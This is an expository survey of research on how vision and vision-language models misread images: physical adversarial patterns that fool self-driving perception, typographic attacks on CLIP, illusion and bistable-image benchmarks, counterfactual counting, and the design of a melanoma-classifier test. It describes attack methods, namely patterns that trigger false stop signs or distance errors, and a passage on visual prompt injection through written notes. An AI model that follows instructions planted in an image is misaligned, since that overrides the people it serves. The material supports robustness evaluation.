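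A car can recognise a false sign without changing how it drives, because driving software combines evidence over time and often from several sensors. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) tested this in a simulator by putting a pattern that a network tends to label "stop sign" on pedestrians' shirts. The same pattern on a full-sized signpost stopped the simulated car. On one pedestrian's shirt, it made the network more likely to report a stop sign but never stopped the car in ten runs. Two pedestrians standing still, each with half of the pattern, also failed to stop it. When two walked along with the car, it stopped in up to half of the runs. Ten runs give only a rough estimate, since a rate of 50% has a 95% interval of about 19% to 81%, but the difference between moving and standing pedestrians suggests that the error has to persist before it affects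 the driving.

### Stripes that distort distance estimates

A pattern can also mislead a car about how far away an object is, without changing the object's label. Some vehicles and robots estimate distance with a stereo camera, which consists of two cameras side by side. The nearer an object is, the more its position differs between the two images:

distance = F × B / d,

where F is the focal length in pixels, B is the distance between the cameras, and d is the shift in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 0.3 metres apart, a shift of 30 pixels means that the object is 10 metres away.

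To measure the shift, the software looks for the part of the second image that best matches a given part of the first. If an object's stripes repeat every 10 pixels, shifts of 20 and 40 pixels match them as well as the correct shift of 30. The wrong shifts give distances of 15 and 7.5 metres. Within the stripes, the two images fit several distances, so the problem is more like an ambiguous image than an ordinary adversarial example.

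The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes experiments in which Sara Rampazzi's team and two Japanese universities projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The pattern made an autonomous vehicle's perception system judge part of the vehicle ahead to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The team found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and neural networks. Ordinary fences can have the same effect, so this is a safety problem even without an attacker.

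The September announcement gives no error rates. Repetition alone does not always cause a large error. In one example from *DepthVanish* (2025), the estimated distance to a plain repeated patch 7 metres away was 7.1 metres. The edges of a patch don't repeat, so they may be enough to identify the correct match. Rampazzi's team changed conventional algorithms to recognise repeated patterns and avoid wrong matches, and also modified the neural networks. They corrected the matching instead of only adding striped objects to the training data.

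### Words mistaken for objects

A handwritten note can also make a network misread an image, without an attacker computing anything. In the best-known example, from Goh and colleagues in 2021, CLIP classified an apple as an "iPod" because it had a paper label with that word on it.

CLIP probably responds to written words because it was trained to match images with their captions in a shared representation. Captions for photographs of shop signs, packages and book covers often repeat the visible words, so reading those words helps with the matching. The written word "taxi" can therefore move an image's representation closer to that of the sentence "a photo of a taxi", much as a real taxi would.

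*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect with 1,162 photographs of objects next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word or phrase on it. The set covers 660 kinds of object and 206 words or phrases. For comparison, the researchers removed only the writing, by covering it with the colour of the note. The model had to choose between the object's name and the written word.

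In one example, a model shown a photograph of a clock with the word "taxi" assigned a probability of 87.6% to "taxi" and 12.4% to "clock". Across 99 CLIP-style models, visible words lowered accuracy by about 26 percentage points on average. The table shows some of these models and several vision-language models that answer in text.

| Model | Accuracy, word covered | Accuracy, word visible |
|---|---|---|
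| CLIP, OpenAI's large vision transformer | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| SigLIP, base size | 99.2% | 81.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion weights | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13 billion | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90 billion | 98.9% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 84.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

Given a choice between the object and the word written on a note, OpenAI's CLIP model picked the word about twice as often as the object. Guessing would have picked each 50% of the time. Larger notes caused more errors.

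Among the CLIP-style models, size made no noticeable difference, but training data did. One vision transformer design scored 88.7% on the photographs with visible words when trained on a large unfiltered collection, and 71.2% when trained on a set filtered to keep only the image-caption pairs that an OpenAI CLIP model rated as good matches. This fits the explanation above, because a model that reads words would give higher ratings to images that contain words from their captions. Models that divide the image into smaller patches also tended to do worse, perhaps because they can read small writing better.

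The size of the language model matters more. All three LLaVA models in the table use the CLIP model from the first row to process the image, yet the largest chose the object 84.9% of the time. The CLIP model's output must therefore still contain evidence of the object, which a better language model can use. Larger models don't always do better, though. Llama 3.2 Vision did worse than a LLaVA model with fewer than half as many weights. Replacing LLaVA's image model with one that was less often misled by written words did not clearly help, and it lowered LLaVA's overall performance.

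The wording of the question may also affect the result. Westerhoff and colleagues asked which entity the image depicted, offered only the object and the written word as answers, and allowed no explanation. A model that would never have suggested "taxi" on its own might still choose it from those two options. The researchers call their reliance on simple prompts a central limitation, and cite a 2024 study by Cheng and colleagues in which more informative prompts reduced these errors.

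A written word can cause a different failure, called visual prompt injection, if a model follows it as an instruction. If a note beside a clock tells the model to answer "taxi", the model may recognise the clock and still give the wrong answer. The problem is whose instructions the model follows. Some of the notes in SCAM contain phrases such as "no left turn", which could be instructions to a driver, but the test counts only whether the model chooses the phrase as the name of the object.

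## Illusions and ambiguous figures in vision-language models

The duck-rabbit drawing is all over the internet, often with an explanation. If a vision-language model replies that the drawing could be either animal, it may be using the picture or repeating what people write about it. The same doubt applies to optical illusions and to a photograph of a chicken, because a model can answer "two legs" without counting. To test whether a model is using the picture, researchers draw new pictures that are not in any model's training data, or change a familiar picture so that the remembered answer is wrong.

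### Bistable images

A bistable image has two interpretations that a viewer cannot see at once. Annotators labeling the duck-rabbit figure would split their votes between the two animals, but each person usually reports one animal at a time and may switch to the other as they keep looking.

*Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images* (Panagopoulou, Melkin and Callison-Burch, 2024), an early test, found little resemblance between models and people. It compared the probabilities that 12 models gave to two supplied labels for each of 29 images. Most models clearly preferred one label. Changing the brightness or tint hardly affected the preference, except in CLIP and, to a lesser extent, one version of BLIP-2. Rotating the image or rewording the prompt affected it more.

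Much of the preference seems to have come from language. Versions of BLIP-2 trained on the same images and captions, but with different language models, had almost opposite preferences for some images. Most models' preferences stayed similar even when the researchers changed the colours so strongly that the images became monochrome.

The comparison used little human data, since three students supplied the answers for most of the images. But the models' answers also differed from those of 70 people in an earlier study, who viewed eight versions of Rubin's vase, a figure that can be seen as either a vase or two faces. People tended to see the vase in two of the versions, but the models did not favour it in either.

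In *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?*, Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026) found a closer match by asking narrower questions. They used a well-known version of the duck-rabbit and 50 new images. To make the new images, they had an image generator draw 100 pictures meant to look like a duck's head in one orientation and a rabbit's head after a quarter turn. They kept the 50 in which another model, GPT-5 nano, named the right animal at least four times out of five in each orientation. No person checked these images. For comparison, they also made pictures in the same style of a duck beside a rabbit, and of each animal alone.

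Most of the experiments used five LLaVA models, which share CLIP's image encoder. All five preferred "duck" for the upright classic drawing, and a slight rotation made "rabbit" more probable. Across these and four other models, the preferred animal switched at a measurable angle in 37 to 44 of the 50 new images. Rotating the pictures of two separate animals did not cause this switch.

A red circle near the rabbit's mouth favoured "rabbit", and one near the duck's beak favoured "duck". People look at roughly the same places when they report each animal. The pattern was clear in the LLaVA models but not in two of the four others.

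Verbal cues also changed the answer, but only if the picture supported it. The researchers told LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model they studied most closely, which letter the animal's name started with. The cued animal received 23% to 43% of the probability on ambiguous images, but only 3% to 5% on pictures that showed just the other animal. Given a picture of a rabbit and the letter "d", the model moved more towards "deer", "dog" and "donkey" than towards "duck".

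This is consistent with the earlier finding that wording matters. Panagopoulou and colleagues had no pictures of one animal alone, so their results could not show how far a prompt can sway a model's answer against clear visual evidence.

#### One animal or two

Takatsuki and colleagues also asked the models to list every animal in the image. They took the eight most probable continuations of "I see a" and measured how much of the probability went to those that named more than one animal. They asked separately how many objects the image contained. The table gives the results for two of the models. For the new images, it uses the angle at which the duck and the rabbit were equally probable.

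| Image | LLaVA-1.5-7B, several animals | LLaVA-1.5-7B, "1" object | LLaVA-1.6 Mistral, several animals | LLaVA-1.6 Mistral, "1" object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic duck-rabbit | 7% | 88% | 0% | 99% |
| New two-way images | 12% | 88% | 0% | 96% |
| Raven-bear drawing | 51% | 18% | 0% | 94% |
| Duck beside a rabbit | 98% | 1% | 99% | 3% |

Even when the figure was most ambiguous, LLaVA-1.5-7B assigned only about a 10% probability to naming two animals, although it nearly always named both when the picture contained two. In the raven-bear drawing, one animal is the background of the other, so a viewer can more easily treat them as two things. The models that counted two objects in that drawing also tended to name both animals.

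A model that names one animal may still be able to report both. When the prompt stated that there were two animals, LLaVA-1.5-7B and its larger version assigned 37% to 56% of the probability to answers naming more than one animal. Three of the models from other families hardly changed their answers.

#### Evidence from inside the model

LLaVA passes a list of numbers for each image patch to its language model. Takatsuki and colleagues converted these lists into the words they most resembled. Some patches of the duck-rabbit gave "bird" and others "rabbit". Erasing the patches for one animal reduced the probability of that answer to nearly zero, so the model relied on them. As the researchers rotated the drawing or moved the red circle, the balance between bird and rabbit patches changed roughly in step with the model's answer.

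Verbal cues, by contrast, affected the answer mainly through the text-processing part of the model. Changes in how the text drew on the image patches explained only about 3% of the effect.

The researchers then copied single patches from the picture of two animals into the ambiguous one. A few of these replacements made the model more likely both to count two objects and to continue its list with "and", so the two answers share some internal causes. In one of the five models, other patches affected the list but not the count, so counting cannot fully explain the list.

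These experiments used fairly small models that process a fixed image once. They don't reproduce the way a person's interpretation switches over time. When a model describes an image as a person would, that is not evidence that it experiences the image in a similar way.

### Reporting illusions where none exist

A vision-language model can answer questions about classical illusions correctly from memory. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because the fins at their ends point in different directions. A model that recognises the figure can answer that the lines are equal without comparing them.

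Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, tested whether vision-language models report illusions where there are none. The test used look-alikes of ten famous figures, including Müller-Lyer lines of obviously different lengths, a grid with real grey squares at its crossings, and an ordinary duck. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini reported most of the look-alikes as illusions, and all or nearly all of them when the prompt described the picture as a visual illusion. They also reported illusions in some control images, such as simple straight lines.

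Five other models made this error less often, but they also got many of the simple questions wrong, so their results don't show better perception. The experiment used only ten figures, so it shows that the error exists but not precisely how often it occurs.

### The instruction ladder

*Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (Watanabe, 2026) gives the most detailed evidence on current models. Watanabe wrote a program that drew 25 illusions in three versions. The normal version contains the illusion. The reversed version usually moves the effect to the other side, for example by swapping the fins on the two Müller-Lyer lines. The control version leaves out the parts that cause the illusion. The program drew each version four times with different colours, sizes and positions, for a total of 300 images.

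Watanabe asked about every image at eight levels of instruction. For the Müller-Lyer lines they were:

| Level | Information in the prompt | Question |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | A false statement that the line opposite the illusion is longer | Which looks longer? |
| 0 | None | Which looks longer? |
| 1 | A warning about misleading appearances | Which looks longer? |
| 2 | None | Which is actually longer? |
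| 3 | The picture is an illusion | Which looks longer? |
| 4 | It is an illusion of length | Which looks longer? |
| 5 | The name of the illusion | Which looks longer? |
| 6 | The lines are the same length | Which looks longer? |

Each question had three wordings, and the models answered each wording 16 times per image. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, each with thinking on and off, gave 460,800 answers in total.

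#### Measuring direction

A plain count of illusion answers can mislead. A model that always answers "top" gives the illusion answer whenever the illusion favours the top line. For the 13 illusions that compare two sides or directions, Watanabe therefore used

D = n_illusion / (n_illusion + n_other),

where n_illusion is the number of answers that name the side favoured by the illusion, and n_other is the number that name the opposite side. Both counts combine normal and reversed drawings. Answers of "same" don't count.

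Suppose a model gives 100 answers about normal drawings, where the top line should look longer, and 100 about reversed ones, where the bottom line should. It answers "top" 70 times and "bottom" 10 times for the normal drawings, then "bottom" 50 times and "top" 30 times for the reversed ones. D is (70 + 50)/160, or 0.75. A model that always answers "top" has a D of 0.5, and one that always follows the fins has a D of 1. Because D excludes "same" answers, a high D can come from few answers.

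The other 12 illusions have yes-or-no questions, such as whether the picture contains a triangle. For these, Watanabe subtracted the share of illusion answers on the controls from the share on the normal and reversed drawings, so a model that reports a triangle in every picture scores zero.

#### What the models answered

The table compares the question about the physical fact (level 2) with the question about appearance, asked after the prompt had stated the truth (level 6). The last column gives the number of illusions for which the level 6 answers reliably depended on the drawing.

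| Model | Illusion answers, physical fact | Illusion answers, appearance | Average D, appearance | Illusions with an effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5, thinking off | 13% | 71% | 0.55 | 6 of 25 |
| Haiku 5.5, thinking on | 3% | 81% | 0.77 | 14 of 25 |
| Sonnet 5.5, thinking off | 0.4% | 89% | 0.81 | 13 of 25 |
| Sonnet 5.5, thinking on | 0.6% | 87% | 0.85 | 16 of 25 |

Sonnet almost never gave the illusion answer when asked for the physical fact. When asked about appearance with thinking on, it chose the illusion side in 85% of the answers that named a side (95% interval 74% to 96%), even though the prompt had told it the truth. Only the warning reduced these answers; telling it the truth, naming the illusion and explaining the illusion did not.

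An inability to detect small differences can't explain Sonnet's illusion answers. In controls with a real difference of 10%, such as one line slightly longer than the other, Sonnet identified the larger side at least 99% of the time. A simple count of illusion answers would have been misleading for Haiku without thinking. It gave many, but its D was close to 0.5, so its choices between two sides hardly depended on the drawing.

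On the illusion drawings, answers that named a side contradicted the false statement 81% to 87% of the time. On the controls, Sonnet agreed with the statement in 84% of such answers, so the drawings seem to have overridden a statement that Sonnet otherwise tended to accept. Haiku without thinking usually contradicted the statement on the controls too, so its answers don't support the same conclusion.

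Results varied greatly between illusions. Sonnet had a D of 1.00 for the Müller-Lyer lines and for the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which surrounding circles change the apparent size of a central one. No setting showed a reliable effect at level 6 for the vertical-horizontal illusion, in which a vertical line normally looks longer than a horizontal line of the same length.

#### Figures that the models answered from memory

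For five figures, the models also gave the illusion answer for the controls. In the Kanizsa figure, three notched discs make people see a triangle that isn't drawn. The control turns the notches outwards, which removes the triangle, but the models still reported a triangle in 90% to 100% of their answers. They called the Fraser figure a spiral even when it lacked the twisted pattern that makes its circles look like one. They also reported motion in the control versions of the Pinna-Brelstaff rings and the Ouchi pattern.

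For the fifth figure, the rotating snakes, both models reported rotation in a control that people see as still. When asked which way the real illusion turned, Sonnet with thinking gave the direction predicted from the drawing (D = 0.99 at level 0), while Haiku gave the same direction for every drawing. Sonnet must have used the picture to judge the direction, although its report of motion in the control suggests that it also relied on recognising the figure.

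#### What remains uncertain

Watanabe collected no human answers and took the expected direction of each illusion from earlier research, but some of the new drawings may affect people differently. The study tested two models from one developer and restricted them to one-word answers. At levels −1 and 6, the phrase "even so" encourages a model to name a side, and other wordings could change how often it does. Watanabe asked each question 16 times, which measures variation within one version of a model but not differences between versions.

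The results also can't distinguish an effect like human perception from learned descriptions of what people see. A model could reach a D of 1 by detecting which line has outward-pointing fins and using the learned fact that people see that line as longer. Answering that one line looks longer isn't a misreading either, because the question was about how the lines look and people give the same answer.

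### Changing the picture before asking

A stricter test alters an illusion so that the familiar answer is wrong, but keeps the misleading parts. A challenge at CVPR 2026, a leading computer-vision conference, used 630 images of seven types of illusion, some original and some altered in this way. *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the entry that came second.

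Their program first changes the picture to make the comparison easier. To compare the central circles of the Ebbinghaus illusion, it removes the surrounding circles, mirrors one half of the image and lays it over the other. A visible ring means the sizes differ. In the Poggendorff illusion, where a bar hides part of a slanting line, it extends the line across the bar. The prompt then tells the model what to compare, and the most common of five answers is used as the final answer.

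| Method | Sample of 63 images | All 630 images |
|---|---|---|
| Simple preprocessing and prompt | 77.8% | 56.7% |
| Adding reference lines and highlighted regions | 87.3% | 73.1% |
| Adding specific prompts and five votes | 98.4% | 90.5% |

The last step combines two changes. In a separate experiment on the sample, using five votes instead of a single answer raised accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, so prompting probably accounts for most of the gain. But the team switched models during development and doesn't state which model produced each row.

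The final system used Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 62.75% on the sample when given the original image and a plain question. Step-by-step reasoning raised this to 68.63%, and general sharpening and contrast enhancement raised it to 74.51%. These percentages correspond to 32, 35 and 38 correct answers out of 51, not 63, so the comparison with 98.4% may involve different images.

The higher scores don't mean the model became better at seeing through illusions. Once a program has extended a hidden line, the model only has to check whether two visible lines meet. The prompt for the Müller-Lyer lines also tells the model to answer "equal" unless the difference is dramatic, which favours the familiar answer. The system still did worse on the altered illusions, which have unfamiliar answers, scoring 82.4% compared with 98.6% on the originals.

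### Familiar objects with unfamiliar counts

The same conflict occurs with everyday objects. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) added a leg to pictures of animals, a stripe to the Adidas logo, and rows or columns to game boards. They asked five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

All five models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered pictures, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers matched the familiar version. On questions about animal legs, accuracy was 2.12%. The overall average includes optical-illusion questions with two possible answers, on which the models did no better than guessing. Without those questions, the average falls to about 11%.

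Later tests found the same pattern in newer models. *Seeing What Is Actually There* covers counting and four other subjects. For *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of images that differ only in the number of some part, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. The table gives the share of correct answers and, for altered images, the share of answers that matched the usual count.

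| Test | Model | Unaltered images | Altered images | Usual count given for altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), counting | GPT-5 | 93.2% | 15.1% | 84.5% |
| *Seeing What Is Actually There*, counting | Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.1% | 19.5% | 73.7% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% | 39.1% |

In the rabbit-style pairs, Claude Sonnet 5 was the most accurate model on unaltered images (96.9%) but scored 47.5% on altered ones. Gemma 4, a smaller open model, scored 64.6% on the altered images. The higher scores in this test don't prove that models have improved, because it used different images and let the models choose from four answers. Reasoning was also off by default. A majority vote among 25 people was 97.5% accurate on the altered images, but this isn't the accuracy of a typical person.

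Models were more likely to report the usual number of parts when an image had some missing (64% to 67% of the time) than when it had extra ones (22% to 36%).

The failure does not occur with every kind of image. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, GPT-5 correctly answered 85.1% of questions about altered industrial images, compared with 72.6% for unaltered ones. A model's score on altered animals is therefore a poor guide to how it handles other subjects.

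#### Why the familiar answer wins

Recognizing the object seems to trigger the error. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds from their altered images, average accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14%. Alzahrani and colleagues replaced the subject's name in the question, for example writing "animal" instead of "parrot", and this made almost no difference. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points. The expectation must therefore come largely from the image, not from the name in the question.

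The correct count is often available inside the model. When Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of the models' image encoders, it identified the number of legs with 95.26% accuracy. The language model evidently doesn't use much of this information.

Alzahrani and colleagues found that telling a model that some images have unusual counts raised accuracy by 4.3 points. Letting the model think first raised accuracy by 3.8 points in the four models they tested. Vo and colleagues found that, on part of their test, accuracy rose with longer reasoning to a peak of about 40% and then fell, although the models gave the familiar answer less often as they reasoned longer.

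An expectation can also come from the picture itself. Vo and colleagues drew grids in which the number of marks per cell followed a regular pattern, except in one cell. The models counted the marks in that cell correctly only 22.44% of the time, and 43.45% of their answers matched the surrounding pattern. The models could not have memorized these grids, because the researchers had just invented them.

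### Errors on simple shapes

Remembered answers don't explain every failure. In *Vision language models are blind*, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) introduced BlindTest, a set of seven simple tasks such as counting the crossings of two lines, deciding whether two circles overlap, and naming the letter inside a red oval. Four leading models averaged 58.07% accuracy, compared with 24% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 77.84%.

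"Blind" is too strong a word for these results. Many models reached nearly 100% accuracy when the researchers moved the shapes or letters further apart. In two small open models, a simple classifier trained on the image encoder's output solved two of the tasks with at least 99.47% accuracy. As with the extra legs, the encoder's output contained the necessary detail, but the language model did not turn it into the right answer.

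Newer models do better. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives a BlindTest score of 87.0% for Qwen3-VL-32B, and a slightly lower 85.1% for the version that reasons before answering. More reasoning did help GPT-5 mini, which scored 62.0% with minimal reasoning and 75.8% with high reasoning.

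## Designing a test for misreadings

Suppose a hospital is considering a classifier that labels magnified photographs of skin lesions "melanoma" or "benign", or refers doubtful cases to a dermatologist. The developer reports an accuracy of 90%. The hospital can't tell from that figure whether the errors occur on doubtful lesions, on skin with ink marks or on useless photographs. A test that separates these causes needs several groups of images, each with its own measure.

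### What counts as an error

The usual reference is a pathologist's diagnosis from a tissue sample, but even this is uncertain. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) cites a study of 60 melanoma cases in three Spanish hospitals, where agreement between observers had a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement).

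A tissue sample also contains information that the photograph lacks. If the sample shows melanoma but careful dermatologists can't see it in the photograph, "benign" is a wrong diagnosis but not a misreading. For each image, the hospital therefore needs to record both the tissue diagnosis and the share of dermatologists who chose each label.

Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, compared the two kinds of evidence. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, judged 190 skin images that a set of networks had all got wrong and 80 that they had all got right. Agreement (kappa) between the dermatologists' majority diagnosis and the dataset's label was 0.08 for the first group and 0.61 for the second. Wrong labels could explain part of this difference, since the researchers chose the 190 images because the networks disagreed with their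 labels. But the dermatologists also agreed less with one another on those images (a kappa of 0.275 against 0.456), which is better evidence that many were ambiguous. Part of the reason was blur and other faults in image quality, which gave the dermatologists trouble with 18 of the 270 images.

Missing a melanoma is worse than referring a harmless mole, so the hospital should report sensitivity (the share of melanomas the classifier labels "melanoma") separately from specificity (the share of benign lesions it labels "benign").

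### Five groups of images

| Group | Contents | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100 melanomas and 100 benign lesions on which dermatologists and pathologists agree | Sensitivity and specificity |
| Ambiguous | 200 lesions that divide dermatologists | Distance between the classifier's probabilities and the annotator distribution |
| One cue changed | 200 pairs that differ only in, for example, ink marks | Share of pairs in which the label changes, in each direction |
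| Altered within a budget | The 200 clear images after an attack | Robust accuracy at several budgets |
| Nothing relevant | 200 images of bare skin, covered lesions, black frames and unrelated objects | Share that receive a diagnosis instead of a referral |

A single average over these groups would depend on how many images the hospital put in each. It can also rise when the classifier gets worse at its main task. *From What to How* (2025) reports a test of a CLIP-based melanoma classifier on images with the red increased. Accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. If one image in ten shows a melanoma, overall accuracy rises from 69% to 81%, although the classifier misses twice as many melanomas.

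An average over clear and ambiguous images can also hide a model's errors on the clear ones, which are harder to excuse. Rikhye and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, grouped skin cases by how far a panel of dermatologists agreed. They counted an answer as correct if the right condition was among the top three. On one set of cases where the panel was unanimous, a model scored 81.6% and dermatologists scored 91.5%. Where the panel disagreed completely, the model scored 63.0% and dermatologists scored 61.6%.

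For the altered images, the hospital would run AutoAttack and an adaptive attack, and check that the attack software works. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compared 102 attacks on nine networks by how close each came to the best result any of them achieved. One of the attacks in AutoAttack scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. The paper also recommends plotting robust accuracy against the budget, because which attack is stronger may depend on the budget.

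The images with nothing relevant in them can show what else the classifier uses. *CAMEO* (2026) cites research in which skin classifiers stayed accurate after the lesion had been removed, apparently because rulers, ink, hair and the edges of the frame still predicted the label. The hospital can cover the lesion in each clear image and score the classifier's answers against the original diagnoses. If the set has equal numbers of melanomas and benign lesions, accuracy well above 50% means that something outside the lesion predicts the diagnosis.

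### Changing one cue

Ink marks are a natural cue to test because doctors often mark suspicious lesions before surgery. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which surgical marks lowered a certified network's specificity from 84.1% to 45.8%.

*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) tests for misreadings by adding four purple dots to synthetic images of light and dark skin and measuring the change in the log probability of "malignant". Comparing each image with its unmarked version controls for differences between lesions, and using both skin types shows whether the dots have a larger effect on one of them.

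The purple dots could still change the answer merely because they are an unfamiliar edit. To control for this, testers can add dots of the same size and position in a colour close to the skin's, and count only the extra effect of the purple dots as an effect of ink. They can also test the reverse by removing real ink from images that contain it. If added ink makes "melanoma" more likely, removing ink should make it less likely. A classifier that responds to editing in general would tend to change in the same direction both times.

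Controls can themselves be badly matched. Rahman and colleagues built an image generator with seven adjustable skin features to find out which ones melanoma classifiers use. To test the method, they trained classifiers to detect a single known feature and checked whether the method identified it. The method failed for "blue-whitish veil", a hazy area over a lesion. The training images with high and low veil scores differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in veil but by 1.22 in visible blood vessels, so the classifier had probably learned to detect vessels.

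They then paired images that differed by at least 2.14 standard deviations in the target feature and at most 0.158 in any other. The method identified the right feature in all 16 classifiers trained on such pairs, covering four features. But 18 classifiers trained on shuffled labels, which had nothing to learn, also produced statistically significant responses. Statistical significance is therefore not enough, and the hospital should also compare the size of a response with the responses of classifiers trained on shuffled labels. Melanoma classifiers responded about four times as strongly to added pigmentation as the shuffled-label classifiers did. But that response can't be attributed to pigmentation alone, because the generator's pigmentation setting changed the veil more than the pigmentation.

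#### Extra controls for vision-language models

If the product is a vision-language model, its training data may include public skin images with their diagnoses. Testing on the hospital's own unpublished photographs avoids this problem, just as new drawings did in the tests of famous illusions.

The wording of the question can also change the answer. "Is this melanoma?" may lead the model toward melanoma, and "Is this benign?" toward the opposite diagnosis. The hospital should write several wordings in advance, including these two, and report the range of results as well as the average. If it chooses the best wording after seeing the scores, it needs new images to measure how well that wording works. It should also ask each question several times, because a model that samples its words at random may call the same lesion "melanoma" seven times out of ten, and a single answer would not show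 that.

### Generating ambiguous images

The ambiguous group should consist mainly of images of real lesions on which dermatologists disagree. But ambiguous images can be scarce in ordinary test sets, and a network's uncertainty is a poor way to find them. In *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022) examined the 300 MNIST test digits about which a network was most uncertain and judged only 18 possibly ambiguous. Most of the others were either malformed or clear digits that were hard for the network to classify.

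Their program, AmbiGuess, generates ambiguous images from an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image into a few numbers and then rebuild it. To make images that could be either 0 or 7, it works as follows:

1. Train an autoencoder on 0s and 7s only. If it had learned all ten digits, the region between 0 and 7 might contain 4s.
2. During training, use another network, the discriminator, to push the compressed 0s into one cluster and the 7s into another, with a gap between them.
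3. Choose points in the gap and rebuild them as images. To get varied images, choose more points where a small move changes the image a lot.
4. Use the discriminator's scores for the two digits as the label. Scores of 0.30 and 0.24, for example, become probabilities of 0.56 and 0.44.
5. Discard any test image whose two probabilities differ by more than 0.25.

The label therefore resembles an annotator distribution, although no annotators were involved. Networks trained on both ordinary and generated digits chose the more probable label for 53% of the test images, about as often as a random choice between two digits would. That label was among their top two choices for 98% of the images. For networks trained only on ordinary digits, the figures were 42% and 64%. The images were also unfamiliar to those networks, so a low score on generated images doesn't by itself measure how a network handles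 ambiguity.

Weiss and colleagues used the images to compare methods for detecting inputs that a network is likely to get wrong. The table gives the AUROC for two of the 16 methods on digits. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation from ordinary digits.

| Method | Ambiguous | Adversarial | Corrupted | Pictures of clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
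| Autoencoder's rebuilding error | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

A hospital would choose the first method if it tested only ambiguous images and the second if it tested only irrelevant ones, but the classifier may need both.

Weiss and colleagues inspected 300 generated images from each of two datasets themselves but left a proper human study for later. They thought most people would see one image, labelled as a mixture of 0 and 1, as a clear 0. They tested the method only on small greyscale images. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) uses a diffusion model, which builds images by removing noise in steps, to make more natural-looking digits near the boundary between two labels. Dermatologists would need to judge a generated image of a skin lesion before the hospital could treat it as ambiguous.

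### Why people must check generated images

A generated image can fail as a test because it shows nothing recognisable, or because it now shows something other than its label. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) measured both problems in five programs that search for images a network gets wrong. It counted an image as valid if a person could confidently give it one of the allowed labels. Automatic checks accepted 84% of the images but matched human judgements only 78% of the time.

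Two people judged each image, and the researchers left out images on which they disagreed. On average, 96% of the remaining handwritten digits were valid, as were 81% of the photographed house numbers and about 88% of the ImageNet images. But many valid images no longer matched their original labels. Only 38% of the valid house-number images still showed the original digit. For one program, 90% of the images were valid, but only 9% of those kept their label. If an altered image now shows a 1 and the network answers "1", the test wrongly records an error because it still uses the original label.

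Diffusion models produce better pictures but haven't solved the problem. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) used a diffusion model to generate images that a classifier got wrong, and had two people check each image. The table gives their results with the larger of two search steps.

| Subject | Apparent errors | Valid images | Valid images with the original label |
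|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 87 | 35 | 12 |
| House numbers | 95 | 22 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87 | 54 | 37 |
| Teddy bears | 87 | 82 | 46 |
| Pizza | 73 | 73 | 63 |

People confirmed as few as 4% of the apparent errors for house numbers and as many as 86% for pizza. The generator was designed for large colour images, which may explain why it did so badly on digits.

The search method also matters. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) reported that people still saw the original object in 79% of its diffusion images, compared with 46% for an earlier diffusion method and 29% for an older type of generator. Only 20 people gave usable answers, and the earlier diffusion method covered two of the ten classes. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026), changing one setting of a generator raised the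 share of digits that people accepted from 44% to 80%. The hospital therefore can't rely on a published validity rate unless it uses the same generator, settings and subject.

When a test uses edited images, people must check the validity of those the classifier gets wrong, not just a random sample. *DILLEMA* (2025) describes a diffusion-based program that edits existing photographs, and only one of 300 edited images lost its original label. But among the images that a ResNet-18 misclassified, people accepted only 82.7% as valid.

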